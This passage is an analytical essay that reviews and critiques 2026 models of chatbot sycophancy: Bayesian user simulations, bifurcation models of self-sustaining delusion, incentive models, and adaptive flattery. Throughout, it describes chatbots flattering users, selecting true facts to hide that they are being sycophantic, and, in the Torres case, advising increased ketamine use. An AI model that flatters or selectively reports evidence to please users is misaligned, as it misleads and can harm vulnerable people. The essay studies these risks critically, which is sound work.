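The paper's rough anchor of 50% to 70% would put real chatbots far above the one-sixth threshold. That anchor comes from a 2025 study by Fanous and colleagues, which tested how models respond when a user disputes an answer. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) reports two figures from that study. The models behaved sycophantically in 58.2% of cases, but they abandoned a correct answer for an incorrect one in only 14.7%, which is just under one-sixth. Neither figure measures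 π, the share of all replies in a long conversation that serve only to please. Because the first figure is above the threshold and the second is below it, the anchor does not settle whether real chatbots exceed one-sixth.

### Flattery with true facts

An obvious remedy is to stop the chatbot from making things up. Chandra and colleagues simulate a truthful sycophant, which can report only real data but can choose which of its k pieces to pass on. It resembles a chatbot that looks things up and cites its sources but is still trained to please people. When a user says that vaccines are dangerous, this chatbot can report supporting evidence unless all its data point to safety. With k = 2, both pieces point to safety 36% of the time (0.6²), and the chatbot must then report evidence against the user's claim.

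The naive user spirals much less with this chatbot, but the rate of spiraling still rises with π and is significantly above the impartial baseline even at π = 0.1. Every message is true, but the user goes wrong because they treat each one as a random draw from the evidence when the chatbot has picked it to suit them.

For a user who is almost certain of the falsehood, a sycophantic reply from this chatbot supports it with probability 1 − 0.6ᵏ. Putting that into the earlier formula gives the value of π above which false certainty sustains itself:

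π > 0.1 / (0.6 − 0.6ᵏ)

With only one fact available (k = 1), the chatbot can't choose what to report and is in effect impartial. The threshold is 0.42 with k = 2 and 0.19 with k = 5, and as k grows it approaches one-sixth, the figure for the chatbot that lies. Much of the protection in the simulations therefore comes from giving the chatbot only two facts to choose from. A chatbot with web search can choose from hundreds and could find a true statement to support almost any opinion, so it would be about as dangerous to a naive user as one that invents its evidence.

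### A user who suspects flattery

The naive user applies Bayes' rule flawlessly to the question about vaccines, but is completely and permanently certain of the false belief that the chatbot is impartial. When π is 1, a naive user who has become sure of the falsehood about vaccines may read 50 replies in a row that agree with it. Even if vaccines really were dangerous, an impartial chatbot would produce such a run about once in 120 billion attempts (0.6⁵⁰), but the naive user still doesn't suspect bias. Batista and Griffiths analyse a user who makes the same mistake, treating examples picked to fit their hypothesis as an unbiased sample. They prove that such a user grows steadily more certain, while the average belief across many such users doesn't move towards the truth.

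Chandra and colleagues therefore simulate a second, informed user, who knows that the chatbot may be sycophantic but not how often. This user starts by treating every value of π from 0 to 1 as equally likely. After each reply, they revise their beliefs about vaccines and π together.

On average, informed users learn how sycophantic their chatbot is (π). If π is low, they take the evidence seriously and become confident that vaccines are safe. If π is high, they discount almost everything the chatbot tells them and stay near 50% confidence. A few still end up falsely certain. With a chatbot that invents evidence, the rate of catastrophic spirals is significantly above the impartial baseline when π is between 0.1 and 0.5. The rate declines from a π of about 0.6, because constant flattery is easy to notice.

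Moderate sycophancy is hard to notice because a sycophantic chatbot can agree with a mistaken user as often as an impartial one would if the user were right. A user who is already nearly sure that vaccines are dangerous will almost always say so. If π is 1/3, the chatbot agrees with them in 0.4 × 2/3 + 1/3 = 60% of its replies. An impartial chatbot would also agree 60% of the time if vaccines really were dangerous. A user who keeps voicing the same opinion can't tell these two situations apart, however long the conversation lasts. They could tell by voicing the opposite opinion, which the sycophant would support in 73% of its replies and the impartial chatbot in only 40%, but they do this less often as they become surer.

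A sycophantic chatbot that states only true facts misleads informed users more than one that invents evidence. The truthful chatbot's spiral rate is significantly above the baseline at π = 0.2 and every higher value tested. Chandra and colleagues suspect that sycophancy is harder to detect statistically when the chatbot only selects among true facts, and the agreement rates support this. A chatbot that invents evidence agrees with the convinced user 82% of the time at π = 0.7 and 100% at π = 1, which only flattery could explain. The truthful chatbot with two facts to choose from never agrees more than 64% of the time, which looks a lot like honest evidence for the falsehood.

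Random invention misleads informed users less than sycophancy does at most values of π, but not when π is 0.8 or higher. The inventions are unrelated to what the user says, so an informed user has trouble recognizing them.

Real users who suspect flattery don't always discount it. Eugene Torres, an accountant whose case opens the paper, came to believe he was trapped in a false universe, increased his ketamine use on the chatbot's advice and cut ties with his family. PPC Land's *Always sycophantic chatbots deluded 50 of simulated users MIT model finds* notes that Chandra and colleagues cite both Torres and Brooks as users who came to suspect sycophancy but kept spiralling. They also cite studies in which some people noticed the flattery and accepted it as deserved. The informed user in the simulations, by contrast, is indifferent to praise.

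### How often an informed user can be wrong

If a perfectly rational user understands the chatbot correctly, there is a limit to how often they can be led to false certainty, because beliefs justifiably held with 99% confidence are wrong only 1% of the time.

In a hypothetical set of 20,000 conversations that matches the informed user's starting assumptions, vaccines are dangerous in half and safe in half, and π takes every value from 0 to 1 equally often. In some of these conversations, the user at some point becomes 99% sure that vaccines are dangerous. Because the user has the right model of the chatbot and reasons correctly from it, they must be right in at least 99% of those cases. They can be right in at most 10,000 conversations, so they can be wrong in at most 10,000/99, or about 101. The wrong cases all fall among the 10,000 conversations in which vaccines are safe, so the rate of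 false certainty is at most 1/99, or about 1%.

This ceiling follows from a result statisticians have known since 1963, and it holds however long the conversation runs or however cleverly the chatbot picks its replies. For example, a naive user happens to have the right model of the impartial chatbot. That user passes the threshold at odds of 130 to 1 and is wrong in 1 case out of 130, which is the 0.8% in the table.

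The published results are consistent with the ceiling. PPC Land reports that the vertical axis runs to 0.6 on the paper's graph for naive users and to 0.015 on the one for informed users, so every informed rate fits on a scale one-fortieth the size. The informed rate at a single value of π can exceed 1% because the ceiling applies to the average over all values. On average, an informed user of these chatbots is about as likely to become falsely certain as a trusting user of an honest one.

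Sycophancy harms the informed user mostly by keeping them from learning, rather than by making them delusional. After 100 rounds of discussing vaccine safety with a highly sycophantic chatbot, they are about as unsure whether vaccines are safe as when they started.

The headline claim is therefore true in two different senses. A user who reasons perfectly becomes deluded up to half the time if they start from a false assumption about the chatbot, but about 1% of the time or less if the assumption is true. Popular accounts tend to merge these results, although most readers would call only the second user perfectly rational. United Nations University's *The Echo Chamber in Your Pocket* has the heading "Even a perfectly rational person can be driven to delusion", and describes the ideal Bayesian as someone who by definition should be immune to manipulation, though even an ideal Bayesian can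 be misled by bad luck. The Decoder's headline describes the result as formally proven, although it came from simulations. The article itself stresses that the user is idealized, that the question is reduced to a binary one, and that nobody yet knows how often such spirals happen in real life.

The paper's defenders can fairly point out that the ceiling has conditions. It varies with the confidence threshold. A user who acts on 90% confidence can be wrong in up to 1 case in 9, and people cancel vaccination appointments on less than 99% confidence. The ceiling also fails if the user's model of the chatbot is wrong in any respect. For instance, they might expect the chatbot to invent facts when it actually selects among true ones, or expect a constant rate of flattery when it becomes more sycophantic as the conversation goes on. Real users, even wary ones, surely have a model that is wrong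 in some respect. The simulations can't determine where these users fall between the informed user and the naive one.

Chandra and colleagues also argue that the low rates matter, quoting OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman: "0.1% of a billion users is still a million people." But the same multiplication would give 7 million deluded people per billion among naive users of an impartial chatbot, where the rate is 0.7%. The absolute rates reflect the simulation's arbitrary settings, so only the differences between conditions carry over beyond the simulation. For informed users, those differences are fractions of a percentage point or not much more.

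### Persuading someone who knows the strategy

Chandra and colleagues compare their informed user to the judge in Kamenica and Gentzkow's 2011 theory of Bayesian persuasion. In that theory's standard example, 30 of every 100 defendants are guilty, and the judge convicts whenever guilt is at least 50% likely. The prosecutor designs the investigation but must report its findings honestly. The design that produces the most convictions flags all 30 guilty defendants and 30 of the 70 innocent ones. Because half of those flagged are guilty, a rational judge who knows the design still convicts all 60, twice the number who are guilty.

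The comparison supports the idea that understanding a strategy doesn't make a person immune to it. It also shows why a rational person can only rarely be led to false certainty. The prosecutor succeeds because the judge convicts when the probability of guilt is 50%. If the judge required 99%, the prosecutor could flag the 30 guilty defendants and, on average, only about 0.3 innocent ones. This kind of persuasion works by raising people's confidence just past the level at which they act, and when that level is near certainty, almost everyone who reaches it must be right.

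The prosecutor also differs from the simulated chatbot in always wanting a conviction. The chatbot supports whichever opinion the user has just voiced, so it would as readily lead them to the truth as to a false belief. The judge also knows exactly how the investigation is designed, while the informed user has to infer π from the same replies they are using to learn about vaccines.

Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) also model a rational user in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, but reach a more reassuring conclusion. They built the model to explain an experiment in which advice from a sycophantic chatbot brought the choices of people with opposite leanings closer together. In the model, two users want to estimate a quantity. The chatbot has an honest estimate but shifts it towards each user's leaning. A rational user knows the typical shift and subtracts it.

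Suppose one investor expects a return of 10% and another expects 2%. The chatbot's honest estimate is 6%, but it shifts its answer 2 points toward each investor's view, telling the optimist 8% and the pessimist 4%. If both investors know about the shift, they can work out the 6%. If they then average it with their own views, they end at 8% and 4%, which halves the gap between them. If neither knows, they treat the replies as honest estimates and end at 9% and 3%, so the gap still narrows, but by less. The gap would widen only if the chatbot told the optimist a figure above 10%.

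The users in the two papers are equally rational, so the difference in results comes from the form of the advice. In Conlon and Schwardmann's model, the chatbot gives an estimate and the user averages it with their own. This reaction, called assimilation, can't take anyone past the more extreme of the two opinions. The user also hears from the chatbot only once, so there is no loop. In Chandra and colleagues' model, the user treats each reply as a fresh piece of evidence for or against, which is called directional updating, and a user who is 90% sure becomes surer each time they hear "yes". A user who asks a chatbot for a number is closer to the first model, and one who repeatedly asks whether a theory is right is closer to the second. In the second case, it matters whether the tenth endorsement rests on anything that the first nine did not.

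### Evidence from outside the conversation

Both simulated users read only the chatbot's replies, an assumption that *Teacher Knows It Best* criticizes. The assumption matters especially for the naive user, whose only protection would be other sources.

The effect is easy to add. Suppose that in each round the user also gets r independent observations from honest outside sources, each as reliable as the chatbot's data, and gives them the same weight. For the chatbot that invents evidence, false certainty then sustains itself only if:

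π > (1 + r)/6

With one outside observation for every reply, the threshold doubles from one-sixth to one-third, and with two it rises to one-half. With more than five, even a chatbot that flatters every time can't keep a naive user deluded. Outside evidence is therefore powerful, but it has to arrive about as often as the chatbot's replies. Someone who exchanges a hundred messages with a chatbot in an evening and reads one sceptical article gets only 0.01 outside observations per reply, so the threshold barely moves.

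*Escape from Delusional Echo Trap* extends the model by treating the genuineness of outside sources as one of the quantities that shape the user's belief, along with the chatbot's sycophancy and the user's own biases and love of flattery. It also criticizes Chandra and colleagues' account of how users move between true and false belief as resting on heuristic arguments and case studies. The tipping beliefs derived above partly address this criticism for the naive user, but no comparably simple formula covers the informed user, whose beliefs about vaccines and about the chatbot change together.

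People can also check the chatbot's replies directly, but it matters which ones they check. Cheng and Reshidi (2026), in *AI Sycophancy from Surprise-Based Verification*, show how users' checking habits could give a company an incentive to make its chatbot sycophantic. In their model, the chatbot may be less reliable on the user's topic than the company has advertised. The user can't observe its reliability directly, so they infer it from the answers. The company commits in advance to a rule for turning the chatbot's own assessment into an answer, and the user knows the rule, just as the judge knows the investigation.

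In this model, the company only wants its chatbot to look as reliable as advertised, and gains nothing when the chatbot agrees with users. A highly reliable source has strong evidence, so its answers differ more from what the user already thought. If users check every answer equally often, the less reliable chatbot therefore does best by exaggerating. When its honest assessment is 4 units away from the user's view, it might report 5. More frequent checking reduces the exaggeration but doesn't eliminate it.

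The result reverses when users check surprising answers sufficiently more often than unsurprising ones. Being checked hurts a less reliable chatbot's perceived reliability, because its answers tend to be further from the truth. So it does better to move some answers closer to the user's view, where users check them less often, for example by reporting 3 instead of 4. Cheng and Reshidi prove that under these conditions every optimal rule is sycophantic at least some of the time. This doesn't require training the chatbot on ratings from people it has flattered. The result is only a possible explanation of why companies build the chatbots they do, since it assumes a company that cares about nothing but perceived reliability.

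Checking what surprises us works even worse in Chandra and colleagues' setting, where a sycophantic reply from the chatbot that makes things up always agrees with the opinion the user has just voiced. Any reply that contradicts the user must therefore come from an impartial round and be accurate. A user who verifies only those replies will find them all accurate and never check the invented ones.

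All of this assumes that outside evidence keeps its weight once the user has it. *Rethinking AI Psychosis* (2026) questions this, describing how a user may come to trust the chatbot over external sources, or to find mainstream knowledge irrelevant next to the private understanding they have built with it. In the formula, r would then shrink towards zero, however many articles the user's family sends them. The paper also objects, more fundamentally, to treating belief as a degree of confidence in a proposition. It argues that accounts based on echo chambers overlook a change in the user's sense of reality itself. If that is right, it is inaccurate to describe a user like Torres as 99% sure of the answer to a yes-or-no question, and a better value of π would not be enough to fix the model.

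## At what strength of feedback does a belief become self-sustaining?

A naive user in Chandra and colleagues' simulations can get stuck in a false belief once more than one reply in six is meant only to please. Sayantari Ghosh, Saumik Bhattacharya and Partha Pratim Chakrabarti look for a similar threshold in *Escape from Delusional Echo Trap*, from June 2026. Their model represents the user's belief as a single number that changes continuously, and it doesn't simulate any messages. The chatbot's feedback pushes the number away from neutral, and the user's own doubts pull it back. The model has a clear threshold for the strength of the feedback, but the feedback can be well above it while the user is still far from certain.

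### From two rates to one equation

The model starts with a user who has no chatbot and wavers between a delusional view and an objective one. While they hold the objective view, they switch to the delusional one at a rate r1. They switch back at a rate r2. If p is the probability that they hold the delusional view, then:

dp/dt = r1 × (1 − p) − r2 × p

The left side is the rate of change of p. With r1 = 0.4 and r2 = 0.6, the two flows balance at p = 40%, and the user moves toward that value from any starting point.

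The next step is to convert p to log-odds, H = ln(p/(1 − p)), so that a positive H favours the delusion. A small change in p changes H by that amount divided by p(1 − p). Dividing the right side by p(1 − p) gives r1/p − r2/(1 − p), and because 1/p = 1 + e^(−H) and 1/(1 − p) = 1 + e^H, this becomes r1 + r1·e^(−H) − r2 − r2·e^H. Ghosh and colleagues then add the chatbot as one more term, aH:

dH/dt = aH − r2·e^H + r1·e^(−H) − r2 + r1

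- **aH** is the feedback. It pushes the user further in whichever direction they already lean, in proportion to how far they lean. The number a is the product of the echo gain (how strongly the chatbot mirrors the user) and the flattery gain (how strongly the user responds to being mirrored). If either is zero, there is no feedback.
- **r2·e^H** pulls the user back from the delusion. Since e^H is simply the odds, a user at 99 to 1 feels a pull of 99 × r2.
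- **r1·e^(−H)** does the same to a user who is sure of the truth.
- **r1 − r2** is a constant push towards the view that the user tends to adopt without help.

The meaning of p changes from the chance that a wavering user currently holds one of two views to that user's degree of confidence. Someone who is convinced on four days out of five is in a different state from someone who is 80% confident all week, but both have p = 0.8 in the equation.

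### The tipping point for a balanced user

If r1 and r2 have the same value r, the user has no leaning of their own, and the equation shortens to:

dH/dt = aH − r(e^H − e^(−H))

Near neutral, e^H − e^(−H) is approximately 2H, so dH/dt ≈ (a − 2r)H. A slight lean in either direction therefore fades when a is below 2r and grows when a is above 2r. The ratio a/(2r) acts like the loop gain in the linear loop, with a critical value of 1. Mathematicians call such a change in the number or stability of a system's resting states a bifurcation. This one is a pitchfork bifurcation, in which a single stable state splits into two, one on each side of neutral.

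In the linear loop, a belief that starts growing never stops. Here it does, because the pull grows exponentially with H while the push only grows in proportion to it. The two balance where a/r = (e^H − e^(−H))/H. Ghosh and colleagues describe the resulting beliefs as extreme and highly certain, but the equation gives much milder figures for moderate feedback. With r = 0.5, the tipping point is a = 1, and the user settles at these levels of belief in the delusion:

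| Feedback a | If they lean towards the truth | If they lean towards the delusion |
|---|---|---|
| 1 or less | 50% | 50% |
| 1.1 | 32% | 68% |
| 1.5 | 16% | 84% |
| 2 | 10% | 90% |
| 5 | 3% | 97% |
| 10.8 | 1% | 99% |

A belief can sustain itself when feedback is far too weak to make the user certain of it. A user whose feedback is 50% above the tipping point ends up 84% confident, well short of Chandra and colleagues' criterion of 99%. Reaching 99% takes feedback almost eleven times as strong as at the tipping point.

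The equation also doesn't specify its unit of time. At a = 1.1, a slight lean doubles about every seven units, but a unit could be a message, an evening or a month.

### Why weaker feedback may not undo the belief

Most people lean one way before they ask a chatbot anything, so r1 and r2 usually differ. In that case, a² > 4 × r1 × r2 is necessary for two stable beliefs to exist, but not always sufficient. For the user with r1 = 0.4 and r2 = 0.6, the condition requires a to exceed 0.98, but the false stable state doesn't appear until a reaches about 1.68, at 72% belief. At a = 2, the tipping point is 61%, and the user settles at 7% if they start below it or 84% if they start above it.

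The false state and the tipping belief appear together at the same point, then move apart. This is called a saddle-node bifurcation, or fold. In the other direction, the stable state and the tipping belief meet and vanish, so a user who was at that state has to move all the way to the other side.

Folds can produce hysteresis, meaning that reversing a cause does not reverse its effect. One of the paper's diagrams fixes a at 1.5 and r2 at 0.4 and varies r1, the user's own tendency to adopt the delusion. The table applies those settings to an imagined user during and after a bad month.

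| | r1 | a | Belief in the delusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 0.2 | 1.5 | 4% |
| Bad month | 0.6 | 1.5 | 90% |
| Month is over | 0.2 | 1.5 | 87% |
| Less sycophantic chatbot | 0.2 | 1.3 | 82% |
| Still less sycophantic | 0.2 | 1.2 | 5% |
| Original chatbot returns | 0.2 | 1.5 | 4% |

During the bad month, the stable state in which the user rejects the false idea disappears. It returns when the month ends, but by then the user's confidence in the idea has passed the tipping point. Even if r1 fell to zero, so that the user would never have adopted the idea without help, they would remain 84% confident. Cutting the feedback from 1.5 to 1.3 barely lowers their confidence, and a company that tested only that change might conclude that sycophancy contributed little to the problem. If the feedback falls below about 1.21, the stable state in which the user accepts the idea disappears, and the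 belief collapses.

Strong feedback does not always produce this kind of hysteresis. For the balanced user, lowering a reduces belief smoothly, from 84% at a = 1.5 to 68% at 1.1 and 50% at 1. We can't tell from the equation whether a real user's belief would fade gradually or persist and then drop suddenly, because that depends on r1 and r2, which nobody has measured.

### Random, reliable and selected evidence

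Ghosh and colleagues next let the chatbot search the web and cite what it finds. This adds a term to the right side of the equation:

− k × (μ + noise)

Here k is the weight the user gives to cited sources, and μ is how strongly the information favours the truth on average. The noise represents chance variation in which sources turn up.

Chance can determine whether an undecided user becomes deluded. In 50 simulated runs that all began close to neutral, some users ended up deluded and others did not. The paper describes belief as a ball jostled by noise in a landscape with two valleys, one for each stable state. Stronger feedback deepens the valleys, so the ball moves between them less often. (The printed formula for the landscape omits a term, (r2 − r1)H, which does appear in the formula for the long-run distribution of beliefs.)

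Raising a affects crossings much more than it affects confidence. With r = 0.5 and the noise settings from several of the paper's simulations, a standard approximation puts the average wait before a user crosses over at about 130 units of time when a is 1.5 and about 100,000 when a is 2. The first user is 84% confident and the second is 90%, so they would be hard to tell apart in a survey of confidence, but the first will probably change their mind by chance and the second almost certainly won't.

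Reliable evidence (positive μ) pushes belief steadily towards the truth. For the balanced user at a = 1.5, a push of 0.30 units of log-odds per unit of time lowers belief in the delusion from 84% to 76%. A push of 0.33 removes the false state, and belief in the delusion drops to 14%. The push needed to remove the false state rises quickly with the strength of feedback, to 0.90 at a = 2 and 6.6 at a = 5.

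A single piece of evidence, by contrast, moves the user once and leaves the stable states where they were. Suppose the same user, at 84%, sees something three times as likely if the idea is false as if it is true. Their confidence drops to 63%, but they still lean towards believing the idea, so the feedback takes them back up to 84%. Two such observations in quick succession would take them to 36%, and the feedback would then bring them down to 16%. On this model, a friend with several good objections would do better to raise them all in one evening than to spread them over a year.

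The analysis so far assumes that the chatbot reports what it finds regardless of the user's opinion. Ghosh and colleagues also model a chatbot that reports only true facts but selects them to please the user. They set μ to −bH, where b measures how selective the chatbot is. The evidence term then becomes +kbH, which has the same form as the feedback, so the total feedback is a + kb. A balanced user with a = 0.8 is below the tipping point of 1 without this selection. But if they give cited sources a weight of k = 0.5 and b = 1, the total is 1.3, and they can settle at 78% belief in a delusion without reading a false statement. Giving sources more weight protects this user from a careless chatbot, but it also makes a selective chatbot more dangerous because it increases the total feedback.

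Chandra and colleagues also found that true facts can mislead when a chatbot selects them. Ghosh and colleagues assume that a user informed about flattery has a flattery gain of almost zero, which removes the ordinary feedback, whereas Chandra and colleagues' informed user has to infer the flattery and sometimes fails. Ghosh and colleagues conclude that a chatbot that selects facts is a harder problem than one that makes things up. But in one of the comparisons they base this on, the chatbot that makes things up has a μ of 1, meaning that its information favours the truth on average, so the comparison is biased in its favour.

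As a practical check, they suggest starting several separate conversations while still nearly neutral, expressing a slight lean in each, and seeing whether the chatbot gives conflicting evidence. This is a version of voicing the opposite opinion, which Chandra and colleagues' convinced user hardly ever does.

Outside evidence also has to be independent of the chatbot. *Provenance-Aware Belief Updating in Human-AI Feedback Loops* (2026) tests what happens when it isn't. In each of three rounds, the experimenters gave a language model one report derived from an AI, plus one to three messages from simulated people who had only passed the claim on. The more confident the model was, the more people repeated the claim. Models that were less sensitive to such inherited reports drifted much less. Averaged over the test cases, the drift and two related errors fell by 65% to 77% in Qwen models and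 by 79% to 91% in Phi models. This shows that discounting repeated claims can weaken such a loop, though only when the believer is a language model. A person could easily make the same mistake, for instance by treating a friend's agreement with a theory as independent evidence when the friend had asked the same chatbot about it.

### Can a few well-informed friends rescue everyone else?

*Teacher Knows It Best*, published by the same three researchers in July 2026, models many such users on a social network. Each regular user has the feedback loop already described, and their belief also moves towards their contacts' beliefs. A small minority, the "teachers", are among the best-connected members of the network. Teachers ignore everyone else, and their log-odds fall at a constant speed v as they learn the truth.

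If social influence is strong, regular users all hold nearly the same belief, so they have almost no net effect on one another. Only contact with teachers matters. Call its strength w, which is the pull of each contact, times the average number of contacts, times the share of all network ties that lead to a teacher. The average belief of the regular users, m, then changes at the rate:

dm/dt = (the equation for a single user) + w × (teachers' belief − m)

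Teachers thus have two effects. They lower the feedback from a to a − w, and they pull everyone towards their own view. If the regular users are resting in a false stable state, it disappears once the teachers have moved far enough, after a time:

tipping time = (G/w + teachers' starting log-odds)/v

The teachers have to overcome a net push towards the delusion, and G is that push at its strongest. The formula predicts when the false state vanishes, but people need some further time to change their minds. In simulations on two standard types of random network, the false state vanished close to the predicted time, except when social influence was weak. The formula was less accurate on a third type, the Watts–Strogatz network, which is probably the most relevant of the three because it has many groups of mutual friends, as real social networks do.

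Ghosh and colleagues ask how best to use a limited budget, defined as the teachers' share of ties multiplied by their learning speed. They conclude that a few very well-connected teachers who learn quickly work better than many who learn slowly. The paper's introduction adds the condition that teachers must start with the same wrong belief as everyone else, but the mathematics also requires the teachers' starting log-odds to exceed the regular users' log-odds at the moment of tipping.

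The table compares two campaigns that cost the same, for balanced users with r = 0.5, a = 1.5 and no other evidence. The broad campaign has w = 0.2 and v = 0.1, and the concentrated one has w = 0.02 and v = 1.

| Teachers' initial belief in the delusion | Tipping time, many slow teachers | Tipping time, few fast teachers |
|---|---|---|
| 73% | 17.6 | 16.3 |
| 62% | 12.6 | 15.8 |
| 50% | 7.6 | 15.3 |
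| 27% | 0 | 14.3 |

The concentrated campaign does better only in the top row, and only slightly. Teachers who start at 62% are wrong about the facts, but not wrong enough for this result to hold. If teachers already lean towards the truth, it is much better to have many of them.

The few fast teachers also succeed in an implausible way: they can outweigh everybody else by becoming sure enough, because a contact's pull grows in proportion to the difference in log-odds. In the concentrated campaign, they must reach odds of more than 4 million to 1 against the delusion before the false state disappears. In a bounded-confidence model, people would have stopped listening to them long before that, because their beliefs would be too far apart.

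The paper's default settings raise a separate problem. The formula for the tipping time applies only if a quantity called the resilience constant is at least 1:

C = (a − w)/(2√(r1 × r2))

With the stated defaults of a = 1, r1 = 0.8 and r2 = 0.4, C is 0.88 before adding any teachers, and teachers can only lower it. The regular users then have just one stable state, at about 77% belief, so there is no tipping time to calculate. Teachers can lower that percentage, but it falls smoothly. The defaults also start the teachers at a log-odds of −0.5, although the text assumes a positive value. These defaults can't be the settings behind the paper's tests of the tipping-time formula, but the paper gives them for its illustrations of belief over time, so the simulated rescue in those illustrations is not an example of the tipping that the paper is about.

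Social contact may not help. The teachers in this model never listen to anyone, whereas *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (2025) uses a Bayesian model in which people and an AI system learn from each other. It finds that with a moderate level of mutual trust, the whole community inevitably settles on a false belief.

*Thresholds and traps in AI reliance*, by Wang, models dependence on AI for advice and comfort rather than belief in a claim. In the model, relying on AI weakens people's human relationships, which makes AI more attractive and dependence harder to escape. Wang summarizes the spread of AI use with a number like the reproduction number of an epidemic. In a socially healthy population, a small group of users grows if this number is above 1 and disappears if it is below 1.

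Yet with the parameters Wang chose, which give a threshold number of 0.85, there is a stable "trap" in which 48% of people are dependent and another 26% are casual users. A small group of users dies out, but a large enough shock pushes the population into the trap. The trap disappears only if the threshold number falls below about 0.69. In Wang's example, contact between groups raises the threshold number from 0.85 to 1.13, so use spreads even from a small group. None of these parameters comes from data. Even so, a network model that fixes everyone's friendships in advance leaves out one of the more plausible ways a chatbot could do harm, which is by changing those friendships.

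### How much depends on the choice of curve

The tipping point in Ghosh and colleagues' equation depends only on how the push and the pull behave near neutral, but what happens beyond it depends on the shapes they chose for both. The table compares their choice with three alternatives that behave identically near neutral, so all four have a tipping point at a = 1. In the last row, the pull levels off as belief grows, as it might if people stop taking their own doubts seriously.

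| Pull back to neutral | Chatbot's push | Outcome at a = 0.5 | Outcome at a = 1.5 | a needed for 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential (Ghosh and colleagues) | Proportional | 50% | 84% | 10.8 |
| Proportional | Levels off | 50% | 78% | 4.6 |
| Proportional | Proportional | 50% | Certainty | Just over 1 |
| Levels off | Proportional | 50%, but certainty for anyone who starts above 87% | Certainty | Well under 1 for a user who starts out sure enough |

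The outcomes assume a user who starts out leaning slightly towards the idea. Depending on the curve, feedback of 1.5 makes that user either fairly confident or certain. The curve also determines whether feedback below the tipping point is safe for everyone or only for people without strong opinions. Akbar and colleagues note that, in groups too, tipping requires something nonlinear, such as a threshold or a majority rule. The modeller has to include this in the equation.

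The exponential pull follows from assuming that people switch views at constant rates, and it looks extreme only because log-odds stretch the scale near certainty. But it implies that the pull back toward doubt gets stronger as people become surer. For someone who has stopped listening to objections, the pull seems at least as likely to weaken as to strengthen.

Other models from 2026 show how much the results depend on how the models are built. In *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026), the AI system pulls the user's values towards a target that itself tracks the user's past values. As with the older averaging rules, neither side can then push the other to an extreme. *Human–AI Co-Evolution and Epistemic Collapse* (Wu, Kang and colleagues, 2026) links human thinking, data quality and AI ability, and reports a critical level of dependence on AI. In the simulation, however,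 the data quality curve declines throughout, and the critical level is placed where it falls most steeply, which need not be a tipping point. Wu, Kang and colleagues describe the model as conceptual and do not claim to have validated it.

*A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (Jolakoski, Trajanov and colleagues, 2026) studies reasoning ability and knowledge. With one set of parameters, the healthy state disappears in a fold bifurcation. With another, both reasoning ability and knowledge rise and fall in an endless cycle. Ghosh and colleagues' single equation could never produce such a cycle without noise, because one number that follows a fixed rule can only settle at a value or increase or decrease without limit.

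Even if the curve were right for the average user, a population might not show a sharp threshold. *Modeling AI Overreliance as a Complex Adaptive System* (Biswas, 2026) derives an equation for how many people accept AI answers unchecked when they see others doing so. If social pressure is strong enough, the equation has a fold, where that number would jump suddenly. But when Biswas simulated 400 people who differed from one another, the share of tasks on which they checked the AI's answer fell smoothly from 29% to 0.2% as social pressure rose. Populations that began with high trust in the AI ended up in the same place as those that began with low trust, so there was no hysteresis. Biswas attributes the difference between the equation and the simulation to variety among people, chance, and the changing benefits of checking.

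The same could be true of belief. A balanced user's tipping point is 2r, so if r varies from 0.25 to 1 across users, their tipping points vary from 0.5 to 2. If a company made its chatbot steadily more sycophantic, the number of deluded users would then rise gradually, without a sudden jump that would alert the company.

Ghosh and colleagues do not estimate any parameters from human data in either of their papers, whereas Mehta and colleagues fit the strength and duration of each influence to real chat logs. In Conlon and Schwardmann's experiments, more sycophancy weakened the convergence of people's choices but did not reverse it. This is consistent with feedback below the tipping point, but also with simple averaging of opinions. Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that topics tied to a person's identity may behave differently, and call for research to find the boundary.

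The threshold would be fairly easy to test, since for a balanced user this only requires comparing two rates. One is how quickly a slight lean towards an idea fades when the person stays away from the chatbot (2r), and the other is how quickly the chatbot's responses build it up (a). An experiment could measure both with mild, harmless beliefs. It could not show how far a belief would go beyond the tipping point, because that depends on the pull at high levels of confidence, and it would be unethical to deliberately make anyone that confident.

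## What changes when the chatbot adapts to the user?

Most of the models so far fix the chatbot's sycophancy in advance, although its replies still depend on what the user says. Chandra and colleagues' chatbot flatters at the same rate π in every round. In *Escape from Delusional Echo Trap*, the echo gain, which sets how strongly the chatbot mirrors the user, is constant.

A real chatbot's sycophancy can change on three timescales. Within a conversation, the model bases each reply on the whole transcript, which keeps growing. Over days or weeks, a memory feature can save notes about the user and insert them into later chats. Over months, the company retrains the model, partly on people's ratings of its replies, which changes its behaviour towards all users.

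### Sycophancy that follows satisfaction

P. Gallacher's *When Conformity Becomes Structural* (2026) extends Chandra and colleagues' model by letting the chatbot's sycophancy change with the user's satisfaction. *Teacher Knows It Best* summarizes the paper as finding that this two-way influence speeds up delusional spirals and can produce sycophancy that comes from the interaction itself. The summary gives no equations or parameter values, so it doesn't show how large either effect is or whether the chatbot adapts during a chat or between versions.

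An invented rule illustrates how sycophancy could appear from nothing. Suppose the user is satisfied whenever a reply agrees with them. After each satisfying reply, π rises by 2% of its distance from 1, and after each disappointing one it falls by 2% of its current value. In Chandra and colleagues' setting, an impartial reply agrees with the user between 40% and 60% of the time, depending on what they believe. Taking half as typical, the average change is:

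π next = π + 0.02 × 0.5 × (1 − π)

The added term is positive until π reaches 1. If a chatbot starts out completely impartial, its π passes one-sixth after about 19 rounds. Above that level, a naive user's false certainty can sustain itself. By round 100, the chatbot flatters in 63% of its replies. The rule rewards an honest "yes" as much as a flattering one, so even a chatbot that is often right to agree drifts towards agreeing whether or not the user is right.

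### What memory adds

Memory matters to the linear loop because it determines how much of the chatbot's agreement survives into the next chat. Take the runaway pair from the earlier table, with c at 0.15, and suppose the user opens a new chat every five turns. If the chatbot starts each chat undecided, each one cuts the user's log-odds by about a fifth, and after ten chats their confidence has fallen from 73% to 52%. If the chatbot's agreement carries over in full, the same 50 turns take the user to 94%. The break-even point is a carry-over of about 60%. (This assumes that the user's own confidence doesn't fade between chats.)

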